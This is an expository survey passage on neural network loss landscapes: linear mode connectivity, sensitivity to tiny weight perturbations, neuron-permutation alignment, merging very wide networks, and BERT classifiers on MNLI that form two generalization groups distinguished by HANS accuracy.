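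Zhang and colleagues found no such separation in GPT-2-style models. They first repeated the alignment of Theus and colleagues on pairs trained with the same optimizer, using models of about 30 million weights, five text datasets and five seeds. The straight-line barriers were between 0.26 and 0.45 for AdamW and between 0.18 and 0.43 for Muon. These results agree well with the earlier 0.41, and the datasets include the three on which Tran and colleagues found no connectivity. Rotating the stream therefore seems to leave a moderate barrier on such data, above zero but far below the 4.35 of unaligned models. When Zhang and colleagues added a trainable bend to the path, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06.

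They then joined a larger AdamW model to a Muon model, again using alignment and a path with one bend. The loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they report, so the barrier was about 0.06. The weights changed considerably along the path, with stable rank rising from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it measures how evenly that sum is distributed among the singular values. It stayed roughly constant on paths between models trained with the same optimizer. Simply averaging an AdamW and a Muon model gave a substantial barrier, and the paper does not report the straight-line barrier for such a pair after alignment.

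The choice of optimizer affects where GPT-2 ends up, but a bent path of low loss can still join the two endpoints. Such a path connected models with visibly different weights about as well as it connected models trained with the same optimizer, so a low barrier along it is poor evidence that two runs ended in the same place.

Behaviour also varied along these paths in ways that the loss on the training dataset did not show. The barrier between AdamW and Muon models stayed small on held-out text from that dataset, but on text from a different dataset, the models in between nearly always had a lower loss than the weighted average of the two endpoints' losses.

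## Copies that differ by a single weight

In the branching experiment, the copies trained on different data for the rest of the run, so thousands of random events could have pushed them apart. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues removed all of that randomness in *The Butterfly Effect* by training copies on the same images in the same order, with the same crops and flips. The copies differed only by one controlled change to the weights.

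### One controlled change

The researchers train a network to step t, copy it, and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights. They then train both networks to the end with the same data order and augmentation, on hardware set to compute deterministically. Without the perturbation, the two finished networks were identical, so any difference that appears with it is caused by the perturbation.

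σ is the size of the change relative to the network's weights at initialization, so σ = 0.01 means a change about 1 percent as large. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on a fresh batch of images, like one extra training step, while a Gaussian perturbation points in a random direction. The main experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, reaching about 89 percent test accuracy. The learning rate rose during the first 2 percent of training, a phase called warm-up, and then fell steadily. The barriers are measured in training loss and averaged over three runs.

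Gradient descent can amplify a tiny difference. If the loss has curvature h in some direction and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance between two nearby copies in that direction by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the factor is 0.9 and the copies converge. Where the loss curves downward and h = −1, the factor is 1.1, and after 100 steps the copies are almost 14,000 times as far apart. This calculation predicts exponential growth as long as the curvature stays the same. In the experiments, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Altıntaş and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

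The amplification requires a hidden layer. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows. In linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, this altered no test predictions. With one hidden layer, the runs diverged.

### Timing and size

At initialization, batch perturbations of 0.01 percent were enough to produce large barriers. The researchers then applied a perturbation of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight still produced a barrier. That change is well below the noise that graphics processors normally introduce through tiny differences in arithmetic. Repeating a run with the same seed may therefore lead to a different basin unless the hardware is also deterministic.

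The same perturbations had far less effect at step 125, which is 0.5 percent of the way through training and still within the warm-up. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 percent of the initialization scale produced a barrier. Frankle and colleagues had located the point at which ordinary training noise stops mattering. The new experiment shows that networks keep getting more stable after that point, but a large enough perturbation can still move them to another basin.

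The direction of a perturbation matters more later in training. Networks perturbed at initialization had high barriers whether the change was random or along a gradient, but networks perturbed later withstood random changes better. A network that is stable to one kind of perturbation late in training may therefore be unstable to another.

### Warm-up, width and pretraining

Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 percent of training made networks more stable, as did replacing ResNet-20 with a wider, shallower ResNet-8 that has a similar number of weights. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but perturbations at initialization still produced barriers. The Adam optimizer made networks less stable. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix describe them in opposite ways.

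Longer warm-up keeps the learning rate low during the most sensitive period, which probably explains its effect. It may also slow training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the starting weights was nearly universal at the learning rates that brought a network to 90 percent validation accuracy soonest.

Pretraining had a much stronger effect on the barrier. Altıntaş and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and perturbed one copy near the start of fine-tuning. With a perturbation of 0.001 percent, the copies finished 39.4 units apart. With one a thousand times larger, they finished 40.4 units apart. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. Tiny changes thus still led to distant endpoints, but the endpoints lay in one basin. (The same paper's fine-tuned language models behaved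 less regularly.)

### Reordering does not reunite the copies

If a small perturbation only made neurons swap roles, the two copies would end in reordered versions of the same basin, and aligning their neurons should remove the barrier. Applying the weight matching algorithm from *Git Re-Basin* to pairs of ResNet-20 copies did not lower the barriers.

Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge that a better search over neuron orderings might succeed, but consider it unlikely. In earlier studies, weight matching lowered the barrier between separately started networks at least somewhat, even where other methods did better. Here it did not help at all, although the copies started with nearly identical weights. They conclude that the copies probably differ in function, not just in the order of their neurons.

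The loss of variance described in *REPAIR* is an unlikely explanation, because the copies used layer normalization.

The ResNet experiments in *The Butterfly Effect* show some sign of reordering. Weight matching tended to move more neurons in pairs with higher barriers, but the correlation is weak, and moving the neurons back did not restore connectivity. An earlier workshop version of the paper had conjectured a link between a network's sensitivity and how easily it is permuted relative to another.

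### Comparing internal representations

The researchers also compared what the networks compute internally. They recorded the outputs of the last residual block, which the final layer uses to choose a label, for 1,000 inputs. Let X hold one network's outputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and shift every column so that its mean is zero. The table XXᵀ then shows how similarly the network represents each pair of inputs. If Y holds the other network's outputs, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

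CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

Angular CKA is the angle between the two networks' similarity tables. It is 0 when the networks have the same pattern of similarities and π/2 when the patterns are unrelated. Reordering or rotating the units leaves both tables unchanged, so the networks can be compared without first aligning their units.

Suppose there are four photographs, and network A has one unit that separates animals from vehicles. Network B has the same unit and a second one that separates light backgrounds from dark ones.

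| Photograph | A's unit | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, light background | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal, dark background | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Vehicle, light background | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Vehicle, dark background | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The dot product of the two similarity tables is 16, and their lengths are 4 and √32, so CKA is about 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. A and B can still give identical outputs for all four photographs if B's final layer ignores the second unit. A large angle therefore shows that two networks represent different information, but they may still make the same predictions.

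For the ResNet-20 copies, the angles ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 radians. Earlier and larger perturbations produced larger angles, and the angles rose with the barrier. The researchers also averaged the outputs of the two copies in each pair, and these ensembles were more accurate when the angle was larger. This result is more direct evidence than the angle alone that the copies function differently.

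Even copies with no barrier between them had an angular CKA above zero. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because linearly connected networks can still perform differently on individual examples. They cite work that is now part of the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026). In one experiment there, Yunis branched 300 copies of LeNet late enough that their average outperformed the individual copies, yet the copies' weights still varied in as many independent directions as 300 points allow. A shared basin can therefore contain many different networks, and angular CKA detects differences that the barrier does not measure.

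### How much the predictions differ

Summers and Dinneen measured how often trained ResNet-14 networks disagreed on CIFAR-10 test images. Networks whose starting weights differed only by the smallest possible change to one weight disagreed on 10.6 percent of images, compared with 10.7 percent when every source of randomness varied, including all the starting weights. In one pair, one network had 41 percent accuracy after three epochs and the other had 31 percent, but both finished at about 90 percent.

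Such differences hardly affect overall quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with one recipe and 60,000 seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Errors on different images were also close to independent. For one pair of images, about 36 percent of runs labelled the first correctly and 61 percent the second. Some 21.8 percent labelled both correctly, close to the 22.0 percent expected if the successes were independent.

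Jordan also reproduced the result of Summers and Dinneen, though it depended on the length of training. Changing one weight can thus alter which images a network misclassifies, with little effect on its total number of errors. However, Jordan found that runs did differ substantially in their true accuracy when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

These measurements support the claim that diverged copies compute different functions, but they do not show that this difference causes the barrier. The very wide networks that Csiszárik and colleagues aligned could be averaged even though they disagreed on many test images. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing randomness, and the networks' final accuracies still varied nearly as much as if the randomness had been there from the start. In the branching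 experiment, by contrast, sharing only 3 percent of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20.

### Whether a better alignment exists

The failure of weight matching is weaker evidence than it appears, because the networks were narrow. One weight was about a millionth of the total, which implies roughly four times as many weights as a standard ResNet-20 and layers about twice as wide. *Git Re-Basin* reached a zero barrier for separately started ResNet-20 networks only at 32 times the standard width.

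*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that separately initialized ResNet-20 networks of one or two times the standard width still have large barriers between them after weight matching. In wider networks, the algorithm seems to match useful structure. At 16 times the standard width, moving one network's weights 10 percent of the way toward an aligned partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving toward an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. At one and two times the standard width, the gain from moving toward an aligned partner was negligible. Weight matching therefore performs poorly on networks about as wide as the perturbed copies, even when they are separately initialized.

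This does not fully answer the argument of Altıntaş and colleagues, because a barrier can remain large even after alignment lowers it. But they base the comparison on earlier studies that used other networks and training recipes. A fairer control would align networks started from different seeds, with the same width and training recipe as the perturbed copies. If weight matching lowered the barrier between those networks but not between the copies, the copies would be less compatible than networks from different seeds, which would be surprising.

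Nearly identical starting weights could also bias weight matching. If both networks keep traces of their shared initialization, weight matching will tend to leave every neuron in place, even where two neurons have swapped roles during training. Weight decay would have shrunk these traces, but the main experiments did not use it. Activation matching should be less vulnerable, and it worked for Sharma and colleagues at the same peak learning rate without weight decay, but *The Butterfly Effect* used weight matching to compute its aligned barriers.

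Yunis gave pairs of networks separate early training, then trained both on the same data in the same order. The networks in each pair were not linearly connected, and the leading singular vectors of their weight matrices, which capture the main patterns in the weights, did not agree. But reordering neurons also changes those vectors, so the disagreement could reflect different structure or the same structure in a different order.

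The results from perturbed copies and very wide networks are therefore compatible. The perturbed copies may differ in ways that no reordering of neurons can remove at their width, or weight matching may have missed a suitable order. Altıntaş and colleagues did not perturb networks as wide as those that *Git Re-Basin* connected. At that width, a failure to reconnect the copies would be much harder to attribute to weight matching.

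## Very wide networks that connect without reordering

Alignment has worked best in wide networks. The usual explanation is that wider layers have more possible neuron orders, so a suitable one is more likely to exist. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues found that width can make reordering largely unnecessary. They trained very wide networks from different random weights and averaged them without reordering their neurons. The averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals.

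### Averaging networks as they are

The researchers trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and trained VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In all four settings, the accuracy of the averaged network rose steadily with width. The table gives the barriers halfway between two networks at the largest width, with the spread over three merges. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points, and loss barriers include a correction described below.

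| Network and data | Width | Accuracy barrier, no reordering | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no reordering | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 ± 0.004 | −0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.155 ± 0.111 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 ± 0.054 | 0.177 ± 0.039 |
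| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 ± 0.051 | 0.173 ± 0.099 |

Weight matching gave a higher average barrier than plain averaging in three of the four settings. With only three merges each and such large spreads, these results don't show that matching does harm, but it clearly wasn't necessary. Two of the plain averages still exceed the two-point threshold that Frankle and colleagues used for branched copies.

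Ito and colleagues also put the neurons of both networks in a random order before averaging them. In the widest networks, accuracy stayed high whatever the order, and the loss barrier was almost the same as after weight matching. At such widths, most reorderings of a network seem to lie in one basin, so sharing a basin is weak evidence that two networks are alike.

The result for the loss depends on a correction. Without it, the loss of the averaged networks never fell to the level of the originals, even where the accuracy matched. A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, which softmax turns into a probability. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class comes first, but it changes how confident the network is, and therefore its loss. The researchers rescaled each network's scores by a single number (the inverse temperature), which they chose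 using 20 percent of the test images, and measured the loss on the other 80 percent. Fitting one number carries little risk of overfitting, but the corrected result, like those in *REPAIR*, does not meet the strict definition of linear mode connectivity.

The evidence is also limited to small images. Ito and colleagues say they used relatively simple datasets because the effect requires such wide networks. The hardest dataset they tried was CIFAR-100, where the barrier also disappeared as width increased. At ordinary widths, neuron order still matters a great deal.

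Ito and colleagues tested whether very wide networks simply tolerate any change to their weights. They moved a trained network in a random direction, by the same distance that separated it from another trained network. In wide networks this hardly affected accuracy or loss. But a random step of fixed length spreads over so many weights that it barely alters the activations inside the network, whereas a step toward another trained network alters them differently. General tolerance also would not explain why the averaged network needs its scores rescaled.

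### When averaging weights averages features

An earlier explanation of linear connectivity looks at what happens in each layer. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the features of the averaged network, meaning the activations in a layer, with those of the two originals. Two networks A and B have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer ℓ and every fraction α,

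c · f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = αf_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_B)

Here f_ℓ(θ) is the features in layer ℓ of the network with weights θ, and c is a positive number, usually close to 1. In words, mixing the weights has the same effect as mixing the features, up to scale. Zhou and colleagues found this in nearly every layer whenever two networks were linearly connected, both for branched copies and for separately trained networks after alignment. The result is not trivial, because the two original networks had different features.

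The property implies that the error rate stays low along the line. If both networks give an image's correct class the highest score, any weighted average of their scores does too. The mixture can therefore misclassify an image only if at least one of the original networks does. If each network misclassifies at most 5 percent of the images, the mixture misclassifies at most 10 percent, even if the two networks make different errors.

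Two conditions are enough to produce the property. One, which Zhou and colleagues call weak additivity, requires that applying ReLU to a mixture of two inputs give the same result as mixing the two outputs. This holds for inputs of 4 and 2, where both calculations give 3 at the midpoint, but fails for 4 and −2, where ReLU of the average is 1 and the average of the outputs is 2. A unit satisfies the condition when its inputs in the two networks have the same sign or when one of them is zero.

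The other condition concerns the weights. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and H_A and H_B the features that reach that layer. If the averaged network receives the average of those features, its layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ¼(W_A H_A + W_B H_B + W_A H_B + W_B H_A)

The terms W_A H_A and W_B H_B are what the two networks compute by themselves. In the cross terms, W_A H_B and W_B H_A, one network's weights act on the other's features. If the cross terms add up to the same total as the networks' own terms, the right-hand side becomes ½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B), which is exactly the average. Zhou and colleagues call this condition commutativity. It is equivalent to

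(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0

which gives a reason why the methods in *Git Re-Basin* work. Weight matching makes the first bracket small and activation matching makes the second one small. In the experiments, the product was close to zero even though the weights and the features both still differed considerably.

### Two networks side by side in one set of weights

The cross terms can also vanish. Ito and colleagues call this reciprocal orthogonality:

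W_A H_B = 0 and W_B H_A = 0

Each network's weights then produce zero output when applied to the other's features, so the averaged layer computes ¼(W_A H_A + W_B H_B), which is half the average of the two networks' outputs at that layer.

The earlier networks that compute |x|, whose average was 0 for every input, show how extra neurons make this possible. Suppose each network has four hidden units instead of two. Network A computes |x| with the first two, network B computes it with the last two, and the unused units have zero weights. Averaging the networks halves each active unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so each pair contributes |x|/4. The total is |x|/2, and doubling the output restores |x|.

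The shrinkage compounds with depth. If reciprocal orthogonality and weak additivity hold in every layer and the networks have no biases, then mixing A and B in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives

f_ℓ(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(θ_B)

Ito and colleagues call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. The mixture's final scores are a weighted sum of the two networks' scores, so it predicts the same labels as an ensemble that combines their scores, and it is accurate along the whole line if the ensemble is. The formula also explains why a temperature correction is needed, since halfway between two four-layer networks, each network's scores have shrunk to a sixteenth of their original size. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, the activations did not shrink exponentially, presumably because batch normalization restored their scale.

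One network's scores quickly dominate as λ moves away from the midpoint. In a four-layer network, A's scores receive 84 percent of the total weight at λ = 0.6 and 99 percent at λ = 0.75. Much of the line therefore consists of networks that behave almost exactly like one of the endpoints.

The measurements fit this account well. In the widest networks, the averaged network's final scores pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of the original networks' scores. As width increased, the cross terms shrank relative to each network's own terms. The researchers also applied A's weights to the averaged network's features and got a result that pointed in nearly the same direction as A's own computation, which means the average still contained that computation.

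Commutativity almost never held beyond the first layer unless the networks had been aligned. Ito and colleagues argue that the two explanations cannot both hold. Two identical networks satisfy commutativity perfectly, but their cross terms equal their own terms and so cannot be zero. Two networks can therefore have a low barrier either because they are similar enough to average or because they differ so much that they don't interfere with each other.

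### Silent neurons and weight decay

Two networks can rely on separate units only if each leaves enough units nearly silent. Ito and colleagues counted a unit as nearly silent if its mean squared input was less than a hundredth of the largest in its layer. In the second hidden layer of the widest networks, 95 percent of units were nearly silent on MNIST and 85 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The shares were 91 percent for VGG-11 and more than 99 percent for ResNet-20, though they were lower in some other layers. As width increased, the active units of two separately trained networks overlapped less. Where a unit is active in only one of the two networks, ReLU receives one substantial input and one near zero, and weak additivity holds.

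High dimension also helps, because for two long vectors u and v of independent Gaussian random numbers, ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.93. The trained wide networks had even higher cosines, which suggests that silent units also contribute.

Weight matching, by contrast, tends to align one network's active units with the other's, and most of them coincided after matching. That could be why matching raised the average barrier in three of the four settings, since interpolation then blended active units that would otherwise not have interfered with each other.

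Ito and colleagues attribute both conditions to low-rank weight matrices. Such a matrix responds strongly to only a few independent patterns in its input, so another network's features are likely to have little effect on it. In an earlier analysis of weight matching, they found that rank grows more slowly than width, which would explain why wider networks interfere less. Low rank and silent units occurred together in these experiments, although low rank does not by itself mean that individual units are silent.

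Weight decay lowers the rank, so the researchers tested its effect by reducing it from 0.003 to 0.0001 and retraining VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Large barriers appeared, and both conditions failed. This is good evidence that training settings matter as much as width, although weight decay affects more than the rank. The optimizer also mattered. Networks trained with Sophia, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, were more accurate than the originals, but their barriers were higher and stayed clearly above zero except on MNIST. The researchers did not retune the other settings for Sophia, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.

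Some theory supports the role of weight decay. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, study two networks trained on different datasets, where every input in one dataset is nearly at right angles to every input in the other. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights already there. After t steps, the weights are

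θ_t = (1 − ηλ)^t θ_0 + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ

where η is the learning rate, λ is now the strength of weight decay, xᵢ are the training inputs and αᵢ are numbers that training determines. The sum over training inputs gives almost no response to the other dataset. The remains of the random starting weights θ_0 do respond to it, but weight decay removes them. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.003 leaves 5 percent of the starting weights after 10,000 steps, while 0.0001 leaves 90 percent.

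Adding the two networks' weights therefore gives one network that performs about as well on each dataset as the network trained on that dataset. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove versions of this for two-layer ReLU networks and deep linear networks. For deep ReLU networks, they prove it only in an idealized case where the two sets of inputs are exactly at right angles. Ito and colleagues trained their networks on the same images, so these theorems do not cover those networks. Their separation must arise in the hidden layers, where leftover random weights would plausibly also cause interference.

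### A flat line between two different solutions

If the average of two wide networks can contain both networks' computations in separate hidden units, the networks need not have learned the same thing. In a constructed example that does not come from the papers, the inputs are pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the sign of the output is the predicted label. Networks A and B are linear, with two hidden units each. A outputs x₁, which its first hidden unit computes, and its second unit has zero weights. B outputs x₂, which its second hidden unit computes, and its first unit has zero weights.

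A mixture with a share α of A has hidden units αx₁ and (1 − α)x₂. The output weights shrink by the same factors, so the mixture outputs

α²x₁ + (1 − α)²x₂

At the midpoint, this is (x₁ + x₂)/4. The table shows four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | Average of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −0.25 |

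Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign as the label in the training and test data, as in the first two rows. Every mixture's output then has the correct sign too, because α² and (1 − α)² are never negative and never both zero. Accuracy is 100 percent along the whole line, so the barrier in error rate is zero. But A and B give opposite labels for every input on which x₁ and x₂ differ in sign. If the correct label for those inputs matched the sign of x₁, A would get all of them right and B all of them wrong.

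The loss behaves as it did in the wide networks. For an input of (4, 4) with a positive label, A and B both output 4, and the standard loss for two classes, ln(1 + e^(−output)), is 0.018. The averaged network outputs 2, with a loss of 0.127. Doubling its output brings the loss back to 0.018. The example also works with ReLU networks, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and two ReLU units can replace each linear one.

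Weight matching would swap B's units so that the two active units line up. The mixture would then output αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is exactly the weighted average of the two outputs. The hidden features are weighted averages too, so the aligned pair satisfies the definition of layerwise linear feature connectivity, even though A and B still disagree on every input where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

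Gradient descent on such data would normally learn to use both numbers, so the example shows only what linear connectivity allows. Experiments on networks trained to rely on different cues provide more direct evidence of what training usually produces.

### Reordering networks to keep them apart

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (November 2026) turns the side-by-side mechanism into a search method. Instead of making two networks as similar as possible, the search reorders B's neurons to make the cross terms as small as possible. For the features H_A and H_B of one hidden layer and the weights W_A and W_B of the next, it looks for the permutation P that minimizes the average over inputs of

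‖W_A P H_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ H_A‖²

P appears twice in each squared term, so this is a quadratic assignment problem, which is much harder than the linear assignment in activation matching. The researchers solve it approximately, one layer at a time, by allowing blends of neurons during the search and then rounding the result to a true reordering. The table shows the test accuracy of the averaged networks, over three pairs in each setting.

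| Network and data | Width | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1× | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 1× | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1× | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 2× | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
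| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 32× | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

Except on MNIST, keeping the networks apart worked better than matching them, and for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 it removed the barrier at standard width. After temperature correction, the loss stayed low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two networks and the sum of their weights.

This complicates the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, which requires only that some reordering remove the barrier. For a given pair of networks, a reordering that minimizes interference satisfies the conjecture, apart from the temperature correction, without pairing similar neurons. Finding a reordering that removes the barrier is therefore not evidence that the two runs ended with the same neurons in a different order.

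The same method can merge networks that have plainly learned different functions. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* describes one pair of fully connected networks in which one learned handwritten digits and the other learned clothing. In other pairs, each network learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the two shared a set of five outputs, so that one output stood for both airplanes and dogs. The researchers reordered one network in each pair and added the weights instead of averaging them, which keeps the scores from shrinking. (Without biases, the sum and the average give the same labels, because doubling every weight only rescales the output.)

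For the networks trained on digits and clothing, the merged network's scores pointed in almost the same direction as an ensemble's, with an average cosine above 0.99. The merged ResNet-20, at 16 times the standard width, correctly classified 83.3 percent of the images from both halves of CIFAR-10, compared with 79.5 percent for the ensemble. Weight matching did worse than no reordering on all these pairs, as one would expect if the networks had few similar neurons to match.

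## Fine-tuned text classifiers that split into two strategies

A flat line can join two networks that compute different functions. Conversely, a barrier can separate networks with nearly equal scores on an ordinary test, as Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They found such barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a transformer for English text. This was unexpected because the classifiers shared all of BERT's pretraining, while image classifiers that shared only the first few percent of training were linearly connected.

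### One hundred runs with nearly equal scores

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers from an earlier study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence of each pair (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier head, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on 9,815 new MNLI pairs. On average, two classifiers gave the same label to 93.1 percent of these pairs.

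McCoy and colleagues also scored the classifiers on HANS, a diagnostic test set that exposes three shortcuts. The simplest is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis) whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. One pair reads:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The words are the same, but the first sentence does not imply the second. A classifier that relies on word overlap gets this pair wrong, while one that distinguishes who visited whom gets it right. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 percent. On all the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 5 to 55 percent, so even the best runs barely beat the 50 percent expected from guessing between HANS's two labels.

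This is direct evidence of path dependence, and it does not rely on measuring the loss landscape. The runs used the same pretrained weights, data and recipe, and their ordinary scores were within 1.2 percentage points of each other, yet they behaved very differently on unfamiliar sentences. Small changes to the recipe can also matter. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that BERT's average HANS accuracy was 54 percent with one training script and 69 percent with another, although the MNLI scores differed by only 0.3 points.

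McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. Juneja and colleagues looked for those minima.

### The convexity gap

They first took the five best and five worst classifiers on the word-overlap part of HANS and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between their weights. The loss stayed low between two of the best and between two of the worst, but tended to rise between one of the best and one of the worst.

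To compare all 100 classifiers, Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

Here γ and β, both between 0 and 1, mark the ends of the stretch, and B is the barrier above the interpolated loss, as Entezari and colleagues calculate it. The whole line is one possible stretch, so the gap is never smaller than the barrier over the whole line.

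Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along a line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero. But between the second and fourth points it rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and falls again, so the convexity gap is 0.08. Moving downhill along the line from each end therefore leads to a different low point. Juneja and colleagues wanted to detect this because they were asking whether two networks have access to the same minimum.

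Their definition of a basin requires that, for any number of networks in it, the loss of any mixture exceed the weighted average of the networks' losses by at most a small amount ε. Two networks can therefore be linearly connected in the usual sense and still lie in different basins.

The gaps were also small in absolute terms. The largest were about 0.16 on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. Between image classifiers trained from different starting weights, the loss at the barrier is usually close to that of guessing. The BERT classifiers are separated by low barriers within a region of low loss.

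### Two groups of classifiers

Juneja and colleagues measured the gap for every pair, using 512 MNLI examples and mixtures at intervals of a tenth. They then applied spectral clustering, which places classifiers with small gaps between them close together and divides them into groups. One group had 88 classifiers and the other had 12. Repeating the analysis with 256 examples gave the same groups.

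The 12 classifiers in the smaller group averaged 9.6 percent on the word-overlap pairs, and the best of them scored about 16 percent. The larger group averaged 30.1 percent. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words and the larger group as aware of syntax.

The larger group was sensitive to syntax but still made mistakes. Another HANS shortcut is to accept any complete clause of the premise, as in concluding "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Classifiers that avoided this mistake tended to belong to the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues infer that those classifiers had not learned about clauses at all, so they had no such shortcut to follow. But the description of them as a bag of words cannot be exact, because every word of "The artist slept" appears in the premise, and a classifier that relied strictly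 on word overlap would make this mistake every time. The two labels describe tendencies, and nobody has shown that either group applies a single rule.

Membership is also a matter of degree. Each classifier has a score, the difference between its distances from the centres of the two groups, and members of the larger group near the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group. The table shows the absolute correlations between accuracy on the word-overlap pairs and such scores, built from different measures. Sharpness is the largest relative rise in loss within a tiny distance of a classifier's weights, so it can be calculated without grouping the classifiers.

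| Measure | Correlation with word-overlap accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convexity gap on training data | 0.70 |
| Convexity gap on validation data | 0.67 |
| Area under the loss curve along the line | 0.67 |
| Distance between the weights | 0.60 |
| Ordinary barrier | 0.50 |
| Sharpness | 0.24 |

The basin predicts behaviour better than sharpness does, according to these values from the 2023 version of the study by Juneja and colleagues. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 6 percent for sharpness and 25 percent for the ordinary barrier. The result for training data is useful because one could look for such groups without a test set. However, plain distance does nearly as well as the convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues suggest that distance may matter most and that the basins may merely keep the networks apart.

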